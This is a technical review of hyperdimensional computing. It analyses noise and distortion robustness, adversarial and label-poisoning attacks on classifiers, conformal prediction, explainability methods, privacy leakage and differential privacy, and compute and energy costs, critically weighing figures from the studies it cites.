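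In *MIMHD*, HDC with 4,000 components and 10% of the bits flipped during encoding and search lost 4.1% in quality with 2-bit components and 12.4% with 8-bit components. The paper cites another study in which 10% noise in the parameters of neural networks caused a 40% loss, about ten times the loss of 2-bit HDC but only about three times that of 8-bit HDC. These ratios are rough because the network figures come from separate experiments with faults in different places.

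"Ten times more tolerant" could also mean that HDC withstands ten times the error rate for the same loss, which is a different measurement. *HyDREA* claims that HDC is 48 times more robust to noise than "other comparable ML algorithms" in a simulation of devices that train a model together over a wireless network. Such a multiple means little without knowing which algorithms were compared, which number formats they used and how robustness was measured.

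A fair test would compare a binary HDC classifier with a binary neural network of similar size and accuracy. LeHDC showed that a binary HDC classifier is equivalent to a single wide layer of binary weights, so the margin derivation applies to both. Any remaining advantage over a deeper network would have to come from HDC's shallow structure. In a deep network, a fault in one layer can affect many units in the next, while most HDC operations confine a fault to one component.

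### Distortions that don't cancel

Random errors cancel because they push the score in different directions. Analogue hardware can also distort every component or similarity in the same way, for example by compressing large values, and adding components does not average out this distortion.

*Robust Reasoning and Learning with Brain-Inspired Representations under Hardware-Induced Nonlinearities* (Chung, Das and colleagues, 2025; preprint posted April 2026) simulates nonlinear hardware distortions in both the encoder and the similarity search. Exponential, logarithmic and hyperbolic tangent functions approximate the behaviour of real devices. With the hyperbolic tangent, a standard quantised HDC classifier with 512 components reached only about 37% accuracy on ISOLET, a dataset of spoken letters, and 36% on Fashion-MNIST.

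Tasks that use binding suffered more. One experiment stored a random network of 20 nodes and 10 links in a single hypervector,

G = ½ · (H₁ × M₁ + H₂ × M₂ + … + H₂₀ × M₂₀)

where Hᵢ stands for a node and Mᵢ is the bundle of its neighbours. Multiplying G by H₁ should return M₁ plus crosstalk. Without distortion, the program recovered every link correctly. With distortion, the cosines between the node vectors all rose to nearly 1, so each node vector unlocked every term at once. The program then got the sum of all the neighbour lists for every node and concluded that every node was linked to every other.

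A second experiment sorted scientific papers by topic, using their text and citations. Distortion reduced the quality of the plain method by 65%.

The team addressed this by training a flexible encoding function, such as a small neural network, with a model of the distortion included in the training, so that the similarities are correct after the hardware has distorted them. This raised accuracy to 84% on the spoken letters and 73% on Fashion-MNIST, made the stored network readable again, and reduced the loss on the citation task to 6%. Increasing the length from 512 to 2,048 components added only about three points on the citation task. However, the method replaces fixed random vectors with learned ones and requires a good model of the chip.

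These results partly reverse the usual expectation about HDC. The simplest classifiers lose accuracy under systematic distortion but still do better than guessing, while the structured representations that distinguish HDC from an ordinary linear classifier can fail completely.

### Noise before the encoder

Amrouch and colleagues extend the robustness argument to noisy data. They reason that a noisy sample is still similar to a clean one, so their hypervectors will also be similar. Whether that is true depends on the encoder φ. If *x* is the clean input and *x′* the noisy one, the memory may store φ(*x′*) without error, but φ(*x′*) still encodes the noisy input. The encoder's kernel determines how similar it is to φ(*x*). A longer hypervector doesn't help because it only approximates that kernel more closely.

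The sign rule can magnify small changes. Suppose a 4-by-4 square covers 16 of the 784 pixels in a digit and makes their level vectors unrelated to the original ones. About 98% of the bound pairs are unchanged, so the two plain sums have a cosine *c* of about 0.98. Thresholding lowers the cosine to (2/π)·arcsin *c*, or about 0.87, so changing 2% of the pixels flips about 6% of the components.

In *Encoding Robust Topological Signatures for Hyperdimensional Computing*, Kusari (2026) trained a classifier with the standard pixel encoder on clean MNIST digits, using 10,000 components and 20 rounds of corrections, and tested it on altered digits. The table compares this classifier with one using Kusari's alternative encoder and with a small convolutional network, also trained on clean digits.

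| Test images | Pixel encoder | Shape encoder | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.5% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Rotated by 20° | 18.3% | 97.6% | 99.2% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | 9.8% | 88.8% | 11.4% |
| 10% of pixels turned black or white | 65.8% | 77.3% | 40.1% |
| A 4-by-4 square hidden | 44.5% | 97.0% | 98.5% |
| Shrunk to 75% | 14.9% | 92.3% | 94.4% |

The pixel encoder predictably struggles with rotation and shrinking, since both move strokes to new positions. Its collapse under Gaussian noise is more surprising, because the noise changes a pixel's brightness by at most 0.08 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. With level vectors that change gradually from the lowest brightness to the highest, and are nearly orthogonal at those two extremes, a noisy image should keep a cosine similarity of about 0.92 with its clean version before thresholding.

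Kusari's breakdown by digit shows that the classifier assigns noisy images disproportionately to a few classes. One possible reason is that most pixels in a digit image are black, and noise can only brighten them. Every noisy image would then shift in much the same direction, and the classifier would choose the prototype in that direction regardless of the digit. The margin formula doesn't cover this case because it assumes that flips are independent of the prototypes.

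The convolutional network's accuracy of 11.35% suggests some caution about the experiment. This is the share of 1s in the standard MNIST test set, so the network probably labelled every noisy image as a 1. Such networks usually cope with faint noise on MNIST. The experiment may have scaled the training and test images differently, which could explain the failure and could also have affected the pixel encoder. The figures for rotation and shrinking are easier to believe.

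Kusari's shape encoder separates the digit from the background, traces its outline and finds its holes (an 8 normally has two, a 0 has one and a 1 has none). It describes the overall shape and each hole using measurements designed not to change when the digit moves, rotates or changes size, and it adds a standard description of edge directions. Random projections turn these measurements into hypervectors, and the program binds each one to a role vector. It then bundles the vectors for any number of holes into one vector of fixed length. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the similarities for overall shape, holes and edges, with weights chosen on separate validation data.

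The robustness comes mainly from the image processing. Any classifier that received the same measurements would probably gain from them, but the convolutional network received only pixels. The method fails when it can't separate the digit from its background, and Kusari notes that severe noise can create false holes. On handwritten letters, shrinking the image to 75% of its original size reduced accuracy from 89.4% to 5.1%, barely better than guessing among 26 letters. There is a proof that the shape measurements don't depend on size, but it assumes that the program has already found and aligned the shape correctly.

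Correcting prototypes after mistakes can also make a classifier less robust. Kusari's corrected pixel prototypes were 13 points better than plain bundles on clean digits but 18 points worse when a small square of the image was hidden. On noisy letters, corrections reduced the shape encoder's accuracy from 57.7% to 50.8%. Correcting mistakes on clean data fits the prototypes to details that may be missing from damaged images.

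### Inputs altered on purpose

Errors chosen by an adversary can do more damage than random ones. In the earlier example, the winner and the runner-up differed in 1,000 components, and the input's hypervector agreed with the winner in 550 of them and with the runner-up in 450. Flipping 1,000 of the 10,000 components at random would change the answer about once in 80,000 tries, but flipping any 51 of the 550 that agreed with the winner would change it every time. Someone who alters the image can't choose components directly, but can look for the pixels that move the score in the desired direction.

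Yang and Ren (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Brain-Inspired Hyperdimensional Computing-Based Classifiers*, were the first to study adversarial attacks on hyperdimensional classifiers. They attacked a standard MNIST classifier with position and level vectors. They assumed that an attacker could submit images repeatedly and see the predicted label and the distance to each prototype, but not the codebook. The encoder has no useful gradient, so they used a genetic algorithm, which makes many small variations of an image and keeps the most promising ones.

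The altered images fooled the classifier 78% of the time when it used a fixed rule to break ties. A tie occurs when the encoder's sum of 784 values, each +1 or −1, is exactly zero, which happens in about 3% of components. Breaking ties at random gives the same image a slightly different hypervector each time, which makes the attacker's feedback noisier.

Some of Yang and Ren's altered images differed from the originals in only 9 pixels. Ma and colleagues report that with the fixed rule, the median was around 100 pixels, or about an eighth of the image, though the changes can be faint.

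Yang and Ren proposed two defences: adding altered images to the training data, and combining retraining with an ensemble of classifiers. The later studies in Ma and colleagues' survey show mixed results for retraining. In one, researchers retrained a classifier on some of the altered images that had fooled it. This reduced the success rate of the remaining images by more than 20%, so many may still have fooled it. In another, repeated retraining on a fixed set of altered images first raised accuracy slightly from about 81%, then pushed it below 70%. Generating new altered images after every round raised accuracy to as much as 90%.

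Attacks also work on other kinds of data. In one study, they changed the output of a spoken-letter classifier in up to 85.7% of attempts. In language identification from three-letter sequences, two attacks that replaced whole words reduced accuracy by about 15.5% and 7%, while changing single characters had much less effect. This is because changing one letter affects at most three of a text's sequences, whereas replacing a five-letter word affects up to seven.

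The same text study found that HDC was more robust than convolutional and recurrent neural networks to changed characters but less robust to changed words. This direct comparison is more useful than the attack success rates from the separate image and speech studies, because those studies let attackers change the inputs by different amounts and gave them different information about the model.

An attacker may also tamper with the training data. A wrong label moves an example from one class's prototype to another's. In an experiment that Ma and colleagues describe, reversing 15% of the labels reduced accuracy by up to 30% when the attack started with the examples the model was most certain about. Checking the labels with a model built from a small set of verified data kept the drop below 3%, but this defense requires data that the attacker couldn't reach.

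### Stating uncertainty

An ordinary HDC classifier always returns the most similar class, even when the input resembles none of the classes. *ConformalHDC* (Liang, Poursiami and colleagues, 2026) lets the classifier return several labels or none. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets the threshold for accepting a label using examples held back during training.

First the program rescales the similarity between an input and each prototype so that it is never negative. If *s_c* is the similarity to class *c*, the main version of the method scores that class as

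s_c · ( s_c / Σ s )

The first factor is low when the input is far from the class, and the second is low when other classes fit about as well. The program computes this score for the correct label of each held-out example. With 1,000 such examples and a target of 95%, the threshold is the 50th lowest score. For a new input, the program returns all labels that score at or above this threshold.

The set then contains the correct label at least 95% of the time, whatever the distribution of the data. This guarantee is an average over inputs, so coverage can be lower for some classes. A variant with a separate threshold for each class guarantees 95% for every class. The guarantee also requires the new input to be exchangeable with the held-back examples, meaning that their order carries no information.

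On MNIST, plain HDC gave the correct digit 86.2% of the time. The conformal prediction sets contained the correct digit 95.0% of the time but held 2.4 digits on average. For spoken letters, plain HDC was correct 88.9% of the time, while the sets contained the correct letter 98.0% of the time and held 5.4 letters on average. The method makes the classifier's uncertainty explicit, but some of the sets are too large to be of much use.

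To test whether low scores reveal unfamiliar inputs, the team left several classes out of the training data. A randomly chosen familiar input scored higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one about 82% of the time for digits, 78% for spoken letters and 97% for languages, compared with 50% for guessing.

A harder test used recordings of brain activity from rats that had learned a sequence of odours. For one rat, plain HDC identified which of four odours the rat was smelling 64.0% of the time. The conformal method recognised the activity of a running rat as unfamiliar with a ranking accuracy of 98.6%, but its prediction sets contained 2.8 of the four odours on average. The sets included the correct odour 79.1% of the time, slightly below the guaranteed 80%, possibly because the recordings were overlapping windows from the same trials and so were not independent.

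Scoring by the second factor alone produced smaller sets of 1.6 odours but reduced the ranking accuracy for running rats to 60%. This score only compares the classes with each other, so an input equally far from all of them can look the same as an ordinary ambiguous one.

Liang and colleagues suggest that an empty set could also warn of an adversarial input, but they tested abstention on unseen classes and running rats, not on altered images. The guarantee doesn't cover altered images, because an attacker chooses them to get past the classifier, so they aren't exchangeable with the held-back examples. They may also resemble known classes. A 6 altered just enough to pass for a 2 is close to both prototypes, so the method would probably return both labels instead of an empty set.

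## Whether hypervector models can be decoded and explained

A prediction set that contains both 6 and 2 shows that the classifier is uncertain but not why. Advocates of HDC say a program can always recover the reason by running the operations backwards. *Hyperdimensional computing: a fast, robust and interpretable paradigm for biological data* (Stock, Boeckaerts and colleagues, 2024) calls the method explainable "because of its reversibility". The survey *The blessing of dimensionality* repeats almost word for word Quanta Magazine's line about the algebra and the system's answer.

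### Three kinds of transparency

"Transparent" covers at least three abilities, and a model can allow one without the others:

- Decoding means recovering the items that went into a hypervector.
- Explaining means stating which parts of an input led to a decision and how much each contributed.
- Foreseeing means knowing how the model will treat inputs that nobody has tried.

A patient record of the kind that Cumbo and colleagues build is easy to decode, since unbinding the diagnosis role returns the diagnosis. But the record makes no decision that could be explained. A classifier with plain iris prototypes does make decisions, and a person can predict them without decoding anything. Except in near-ties, it picks the species whose flowers have the smallest average distance to the new flower, which anyone can calculate from the table. This rule no longer holds once the prototypes are adjusted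 to correct mistakes.

A known codebook is no guarantee of foresight. Kusari's pixel classifier had one, and its collapse under faint noise was still a surprise.

### The argument from reversibility

The case for transparency rests on three premises:

1. A program can undo every operation.
2. The codebook gives the meaning of every vector that went into the result.
3. The decision depends only on similarities between hypervectors built this way.

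If all three hold, a person can trace any decision back to named parts of the input.

A program can undo binding and permutation, but bundling loses information. In the ISOLET speech data, each letter has about 240 training recordings with 617 measurements each. Bundling them puts about 148,000 bound pairs into one prototype, and no readout could recover them all from 10,000 signs. The prototype keeps only a summary of each measurement. With the level vectors of the iris example, a plain prototype is most similar to the level with the smallest average distance to the training values. That level is the median, so clean-up returns the class median.

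A median can mislead if half the members of a class have the lowest value of a feature and half have the highest. Every level then has the same average distance from the members' values, so crosstalk determines which one clean-up returns. This could easily be a middle value that no member has. The classifier can't distinguish the extremes from the middle either, so the readout describes the model accurately even though it misrepresents the data. In the exclusive-or problem, the same kind of information loss makes the two prototypes identical.

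The sign rule discards more information, since it gives a component the same value whether 121 of the 240 recordings agree on it or all 240 do.

Interpreting a hypervector requires the codebook because no single component means anything by itself, as *The blessing of dimensionality* also acknowledges. A linear classifier on raw measurements has one weight for each measurement, while each of the 10,000 weights in an HDC classifier applies to a random mixture of all the measurements. Without the codebook, a person can't tell what that mixture represents.

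Encoders such as random projection have no explicitly named parts, but the weights of one measurement across all 10,000 components form a vector that can serve as its name. Random Fourier features are harder to invert because each component is the cosine of a weighted sum. *Explainable Differential Privacy-Hyperdimensional Computing for Balancing Privacy and Transparency in Additive Manufacturing* (2024) notes that direct inversion recovers such a sum only up to multiples of 2π, so it cannot distinguish a sum of 1 from a sum of about 7.28.

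Learned encoders are a more serious problem. *DEBUG-HD* (Ghanathe and Wilton, 2024) describes a classifier for very small devices that identifies what has corrupted an input, such as noise, blur or weather. Its input is the output of an inner layer of another neural network. Ghanathe and Wilton trained a two-layer network on these outputs and used the signs of its first-layer weights as the encoder. With 300 components, this raised accuracy from 42% to 68% on small photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, while the two-layer network itself reached 85%. Inverting this encoder would at best recover the inner layer's activations, and nobody chose what those activations represent.

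For images, Stock and colleagues similarly recommend encoding a hidden layer of a deep network as an effective alternative to encoding the pixels. A program could then reverse the hypervector operations back to the hidden layer, but not to the picture.

When a neural network processes the input first, the decision does not depend only on the hypervectors, because much of the computation happens before they are created. Even without a network, listing what the input and the prototypes contain does not explain the decision. The classifier compares total similarities, so an explanation has to show how much each feature contributes to each total.

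### One curve per feature

For the record encoder, this division is simple. If the input's hypervector is a plain sum of bound pairs, its score against the prototype of class *c* is

⟨P_c, φ(x)⟩ = Σⱼ ⟨P_c, Nⱼ × L(xⱼ)⟩

where Nⱼ is the name vector of feature *j* and L(xⱼ) is the level vector of its value. Each term depends on one measurement only. For the first flower in the iris table and plain prototypes, the terms are roughly as follows, scaled so that a perfect match with every flower of the species would give 1:

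| Feature | *Setosa* | *Versicolor* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| Sepal width | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Petal length | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Petal width | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Total | 3.75 | 2.51 | 1.24 |

The classifier chooses *setosa* over *versicolor*, and petal measurements account for almost three quarters of *setosa*'s lead. With 10,000 components, crosstalk would change each entry by a hundredth or two. This breakdown explains the decision completely, without approximation.

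Statisticians call a model of this form additive. It has one curve per feature and class, and a class's score is the sum of its curves' heights at the input's values. A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. For the irises, 3 classes and 4 features give 12 curves of 101 numbers each, or 1,212 numbers in total. Once a program has computed them, it could delete the hypervectors and still give the same answers.

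The transparency comes from scoring each feature separately, which doesn't require hypervectors. Someone who wants this kind of explanation could therefore fit an ordinary additive model to the measurements and avoid the crosstalk. Plain prototypes also restrict the model, because an average of distances can produce only a single-peaked curve. Training that corrects mistakes allows more complicated shapes, because it gives some examples negative weight.

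Additive models also cannot represent interactions between features, such as exclusive-or. Adding products of features fixes this, but every pair then needs its own entries in the explanation. Explanations can be too large even without products. The curves for spoken letters consist of 336,882 numbers, one for each combination of 617 measurements, 26 letters and 21 levels per measurement. A person could hardly use that many numbers to predict the model's next decision, although a program can use them to explain any single decision.

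If the program applies the sign rule to the input's hypervector, the division is no longer exact, but it is still a good approximation when there are many features.

### Comparing similarity curves

In September 2025, Smets, Van Leekwijck and colleagues wrote in *Explaining and interpreting hyperdimensional computing classifiers on tabular data* that nobody had explicitly explored how to explain an HDC classifier. The closest earlier work ranked the electrodes in recordings of brain activity by building new prototypes from one electrode at a time and checking how far apart the two classes were. The method in the 2025 paper instead uses the classifier's existing prototypes.

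To find how much a feature contributed to the classification of one sample, the program does the following:

1. Multiply each class prototype by the feature's name vector.
2. Compute the similarity of the result to each of the 21 level vectors. This gives one curve per class.
3. Do the same with the sample's hypervector.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the sample's curve and each class's curve. It is 1 if both curves put the levels in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders.
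5. Take the correlation with the predicted class and subtract the highest correlation with any other class. The result is the feature's importance.

The class curves in step 2 are the curves of the additive model, because multiplying the prototype by Nⱼ and comparing it with a level gives the same number as comparing the prototype with Nⱼ times that level. The program could take the value of each class's curve at the sample's own level and subtract these values. Smets and colleagues instead compare the shapes of the curves using rank correlation, which ignores how high or steep they are.

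The importance score can rank features in the wrong order, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a sample has the highest level of two features. Over the first feature's levels, similarity rises steadily from 0.500 to 0.502 for the predicted class and falls steadily from 0.502 to 0.500 for the rival. The correlations are 1 and −1, so the importance is 2, the maximum, although at the highest level the predicted class's similarity is only 0.002 above the rival's. Over the second feature's levels, similarity rises steadily from 0.50 to 0.60 for the predicted class and from 0.50 to 0.55 for the rival. Both correlations are 1, so the importance is zero, although the predicted class's similarity is 0.05 above the rival's at the highest level.

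Noise makes this worse. With 10,000 components, crosstalk alone typically tilts a curve by about 0.007 from one end to the other, which is more than the whole slope of the first feature. The sample's curve is especially vulnerable when there are many features. A binary hypervector's cosine with each of its bound pairs is about 0.18 when there are 21 pairs but only 0.03 when there are 617, and chance alone produces values around 0.01. The program could avoid noise in the sample's curve by using the sample's measurements, which it already has, instead of decoding them.

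A second version of the method describes the whole classifier. For each feature, it correlates the curves of every pair of classes, and it ranks features higher when their curves agree less. On recordings of fetal heart rate, the top feature was the percentage of time with abnormal long-term variability. Its decoded value was low for normal recordings, average for suspect ones and high for pathological ones. This pattern is easy to understand and medically plausible.

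The explanation of one recording is harder to interpret, because the classifier labelled it normal partly for its low mean short-term variability, and obstetricians generally treat low variability as a warning sign. "Low" here means near the bottom of the dataset's range, which may still be clinically ordinary, and a doctor would need to know that before relying on the explanation.

### How faithful the explanations were

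Smets and colleagues tested the method on the heart recordings, smartphone motion data and spoken letters. They also compared it with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which can explain any classifier without access to its internals. LIME makes random variations of the sample, 5,000 in this case, and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to variations close to the original. The linear model's coefficients serve as the feature importances.

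Two further checks used damaged classifiers. In one, the researchers replaced the trained prototypes with random vectors. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training data and retrained the classifier. An explanation that reflects what the classifier has learned should change completely in both cases, so its correlation with the original explanation should be near zero.

| | Fetal heart rate | Phone motion | Spoken letters |
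|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 21 | 561 | 617 |
| Classes | 3 | 6 | 26 |
| Accuracy on test data | 74.7% | 86.4% | 90.5% |
| Correlation with explanations from random prototypes | 0.024 | −0.022 | −0.018 |
| Correlation with explanations after shuffling labels | −0.080 | 0.077 | 0.205 |
| Correlation with LIME | 0.560 | 0.159 | 0.133 |
| Seconds per explanation | 0.04 | 9.3 | 32.2 |
| Seconds per explanation, LIME | 1.3 | 160 | 124 |

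The method passes the check with random prototypes, but its result for spoken letters in the check with shuffled labels is worse than the paper's summary suggests. Its explanations of the original classifier agree more with its explanations of a classifier trained on shuffled labels (0.205) than with LIME's explanations of the original classifier (0.133).

Smets and colleagues attribute the low agreement with LIME on the two larger datasets to the number of features, because two methods are less likely to give a feature exactly the same rank when there are more features. But rank correlation doesn't require exact matches. Two rankings of 617 features that broadly agree would still correlate highly, so the two methods do disagree.

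The deletion test gives some idea of which method is better. The program replaces the bound pairs in a sample's hypervector with random vectors, starting with the feature the method ranks most important. After each step it measures the margin, which is how much more similar the hypervector is to the correct class than to the closest other class. If the classifier was right, removing the features it relied on should lower the margin quickly, so a better method should give a smaller area under the margin curve. If the classifier was wrong, removing the features that misled it should raise the margin, so a better method should give a larger area.

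| Ranking | Heart, right | Motion, right | Letters, right | Heart, wrong | Motion, wrong | Letters, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity curves | 0.313 | 0.314 | 0.322 | 0.639 | 0.586 | 0.443 |
| LIME | 0.432 | 0.441 | 0.493 | 0.570 | 0.511 | 0.494 |
| Random | 0.478 | 0.450 | 0.499 | 0.531 | 0.509 | 0.492 |

For correctly classified samples, the similarity curves do much better than a random ranking on all three datasets, which is the best evidence that the method finds features the classifier uses. LIME is barely better than random on the spoken letters, so whether the curves agree with it there means little. The test may also favour the similarity curves, because it replaces parts of the hypervector with vectors that no real recording could produce, whereas LIME relies on changes to the measurements.

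For misclassified letters, the similarity curves do worse than a random ranking. They also do worse on the insertion test, which adds features instead of removing them, scoring 0.554 against 0.505 for random (lower is better). Smets and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the method is faithful for misclassified samples too. The poor results on letters matter because users most need an explanation when the model is wrong.

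A faithful explanation is of little use if the classifier is inaccurate. On the heart data, this classifier's test accuracy was 74.7%. Normal recordings make up 77.4% of the training data, so if the test data have a similar mix, answering "normal" every time would be slightly more accurate. The classifier's accuracy was higher on the training data, at 88.4%, so some of what the explanations describe may be overfitting.

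The paper also emphasises speed. Its method is about 34 times faster than LIME on the heart data but only four times faster on the letter data, where explaining all 1,559 test recordings would take about 14 hours. Storing the additive model's curves once would reduce each explanation to about 16,000 lookups.

### A trained encoder with named parts

*Graph-Structured Hyperdimensional Computing for Data-Efficient and Explainable Process–Structure–Property Prediction* (Ge, Vellore and colleagues, 2026) applies explainable hyperdimensional computing to manufacturing. The data come from a process that makes tiny three-dimensional structures with a laser. There are only dozens of specimens because each one requires fabrication, microscopy and electrical testing. The model predicts which range a specimen's sheet resistance falls in.

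Engineers first draw a graph of which process settings can affect which features of the structure, and which of these can affect the resistance. The program bundles related measurements into groups and binds groups only where the graph has an arrow. It then compares the result with class prototypes, which it also uses to produce explanations. These can give the contribution of one measurement, of a group, or of each measurement within its group. Ge and colleagues want the group level because their measurements depend on each other, so ranking them one by one can be misleading. This objection also applies to the similarity curves and to LIME's linear coefficients.

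The encoder is trained, but it is less opaque than the one in *DEBUG-HD*. It learns a separate embedding for each named measurement, so an engineer could inspect how the vector for one setting changes with its value. Ge and colleagues argue that fixed random encoders do worse here because they treat all measurements alike, even though the measurements differ in scale and noise. A learned encoder can therefore remain transparent unless it mixes the measurements into features that no one can name.

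The model's accuracy averaged 91.0% over 1,000 random divisions of the data, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points, and was 89.6% on types of process absent from training. But accuracy doesn't show that the explanations are right. Also, if the engineers leave a real influence out of the graph, the model can't represent it and no explanation will mention it. Ge and colleagues say the method is no substitute for validation against the physics.

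### What a decodable model reveals about its data

The operations that let a designer read a hypervector work equally well for anyone else with the codebook. *Prive-HD* goes as far as to say that HDC has "virtually no privacy" for this reason. It considers a small device that encodes its data and sends the hypervector to a server for classification. Suppose the encoder multiplies each pixel's random vector B_k by the pixel's brightness v_k and adds the results:

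H = Σ v_k B_k

To recover pixel *m*, an eavesdropper multiplies H by B_m component by component and averages:

v_m ≈ (1/D) · ⟨H, B_m⟩

The other pixels add only crosstalk. Doing this for all 784 pixels produced recognisable handwritten digits, with a typical error of about 7% of the full brightness range. An attacker can recover the pixels exactly with ordinary linear algebra, because with 10,000 components the formula for H gives 10,000 linear equations in 784 unknowns.

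Trained models can leak as well. If two versions of a model with plain prototypes differ by one training example, then

P_new − P_old = φ(x)

and the attacker can decode φ(x) to recover the example. A hospital that published an updated model after every new patient would in effect publish the patients' records. A single model reveals much less. Decoding one prototype of this kind gives the average of the class, which exposes an individual only if the class has very few members. Signs and corrections also make the subtraction inexact.

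Federated learning is exposed to this attack because many devices train a shared model and repeatedly send updates to a server. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Differentially Private Hyperdimensional Computing* (2024) lists threats that include reconstructing the training data and inferring whether it contained a particular record.

Neural networks can also leak their training data, and *TLDR* reconstructs close likenesses of training images from the parameters of several kinds of network. *Prive-HD* is probably right that a network's non-linear operations conceal more, since they rule out a simple formula like the ones above, but these operations don't guarantee privacy.

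One defence is to degrade the hypervector before sending it. *Prive-HD* keeps only the signs of the components and sets some components to zero, while the server keeps its full prototypes. On spoken letters, sending only signs reduced accuracy by about half a percentage point, to 92.8%, and also zeroing half the components left it above 91%. The same treatment raised the typical error in reconstructed images of digits from about 7% to 22% of the brightness range, but zeroing components soon caused a steep loss of accuracy on the digits. The reconstruction error is also for only one decoding method, and an attacker who knows what digits look like could probably recover more.

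Differential privacy offers a guarantee that holds against any method of attack. A training procedure is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. *Prive-HD* uses a version that allows this bound to fail with a probability of 1 in 100,000. It meets this standard by adding random noise to the finished prototypes, in proportion to how much one record can change them.

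In HDC, adding one recording to a class changes every component of the class hypervector. For a plain sum with 617 features and 10,000 components, the length of the change is √(10,000 × 617), or about 2,484. Differential privacy with ε = 1 then requires noise with a standard deviation of about 11,800 per component. A single recording typically contributes about 25 to a component, so 240 recordings that all agreed would add up to about 6,000, roughly half the standard deviation of the noise. Dropping most components and reducing the rest to −1, 0 or +1 cuts the length of the change to 22.3 and the standard deviation of the noise to about 106. This is still large for a class of 240 recordings, but tolerable for a class with many thousands.

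On a face-recognition dataset, the private model with ε = 1 came within 1.4% of the accuracy of the ordinary one, while ε = 0.5 caused a significant loss of accuracy. On handwritten digits, ε = 2 reduced accuracy by about 1%, compared with about 4% for a private neural network in an earlier study. An ε of 2 still allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of 7.4.

The privacy guarantee in *Prive-HD* assumes that training adds each record to its prototype only once. The paper also describes correcting the model's mistakes after dropping components. This step can add a record several times, and a record can change which other records the program corrects. If the private models included this step, their noise was too small for the guarantee. Omitting it would remove corrections that HDC classifiers need to be competitive.

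A designer can also restrict who can decode the hypervectors. *HDLock* (2022) protects the encoding, mainly to stop competitors from copying a model, and *EP-HDC* (2025) works with encrypted parameters. Encryption needn't degrade the hypervectors, though according to *Prive-HD* the usual methods of computing on encrypted data are too demanding for small devices. When the codebook is kept secret, a patient or outside auditor without it can't check an explanation and has to trust the owner's account of the decision.

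## Speed, memory and energy

HDC's claimed efficiency matters most for small, battery-powered devices. Its operations are simple and mostly treat each vector component separately, so a chip can run thousands at once. One pass through the data can be enough to train a model. Because the model tolerates errors, the chip can be cheap, run at a low voltage or even be slightly faulty. Cumbo and Chicco (2025) make many of these points in *Hyperdimensional computing in biomedical sciences*, a review of medical and biological applications, and call HDC suitable for real-time use where resources are scarce.

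Each premise is partly true, but together they don't establish that HDC is efficient. A classification that needs millions of operations can take a lot of time and energy even if each operation takes very little.

### Counting the work for one spoken letter

The ISOLET speech data have 617 features per recording and 26 classes. With binary hypervectors of 10,000 components, the 26 class prototypes take up 260,000 bits, or 32.5 kB. The random vectors that identify the features take up 6.17 million bits, or about 771 kB, which is more memory than many small devices have. A program can regenerate these vectors when needed instead of storing them, for example by keeping one random vector of 1.25 kB and rotating it by one more place for each feature.

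Encoding a recording takes 6.17 million bit operations to bind each of the 617 feature vectors to a level vector, and about as many additions to sum the results. Comparing the finished hypervector with 26 prototypes takes only 260,000 bit operations, plus some counting. Encoding therefore accounts for about 96% of the bit operations.

A linear classifier on the raw measurements needs 617 × 26 = 16,042 weights and the same number of multiply-adds. With 8-bit weights it takes up 16 kB, half as much as the HDC prototypes alone.

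For *n* features, C classes and hypervectors of length D, HDC takes about D(*n* + C) bit operations and the linear classifier takes *n*C multiply-adds. HDC needs fewer operations only if D is below *n*C/(*n* + C), which is about 25 for these data. Hypervectors are much longer than that, so any savings have to come from each bit operation taking less time or energy than a multiply-add.

### Bit operations and multiply-adds

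A bit operation such as XOR needs a tiny circuit. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers the way children learn in school combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, which makes 64 one-bit products. A 32-bit floating-point multiplication involves two 24-bit numbers and therefore 576 one-bit products. Counting one-bit products gives a rough common scale, although it leaves out the additions that every method also needs:

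| Classifier for ISOLET | Memory for vectors or weights | One-bit products per recording |
|---|---|---|
| HDC, 10,000 binary components | 804 kB, or 34 kB with rotation | 6.4 million |
| Linear, 8-bit | 16 kB | 1.0 million |
| Linear, 32-bit floating point | 64 kB | 9.2 million |
| Neural network with 512 hidden units, 8-bit | 329 kB | 21 million |
| The same network with 1-bit weights | 41 kB | 2.5 million |

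The HDC figures leave out the level vectors, and the last row assumes 8-bit inputs. HDC does better than a floating-point linear classifier but worse than the 8-bit version. It beats the 8-bit neural network by a factor of three and loses to the binary one by a similar factor. Whether HDC counts as efficient can therefore depend on how many bits the model it is compared with uses.

Speed also depends on the hardware. An ordinary 64-bit processor can apply XOR to 64 components in one instruction, so the 6.4 million bit operations take about 100,000 instructions. The additions pack less efficiently, because each component needs a ten-bit counter to reach 617. The same processor has a fast multiplier and can do a multiply-add in about one instruction, so the linear classifier needs only around 16,000 instructions. HDC does better on a chip designed for it, because a great many XOR gates can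 fit in the area of a few multipliers.

HDC's boundaries are more flexible than those of a linear classifier, so it is fairer to compare HDC with classifiers that have curved boundaries. A kernel support vector machine that kept 3,000 of the roughly 6,200 training recordings would need 1.85 million multiply-adds per classification. HDC replaces those 3,000 comparisons with 26. But a linear support vector machine trained on the same hypervectors gets the same reduction, and if it stores one vector per class in the same number format, it uses exactly the same resources to run as HDC.

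Using hypervectors is sometimes wasteful. If the encoder returns a plain sum of bound pairs, a program can replace the hypervectors with the stored curves of the additive model and classify a recording with only 16,042 lookups and additions.

### How independent the components are

Comparing two hypervectors isn't fully parallel, because it requires adding up the results from all their components. A chip does this with a tree of adders, which adds few steps but needs more circuitry.

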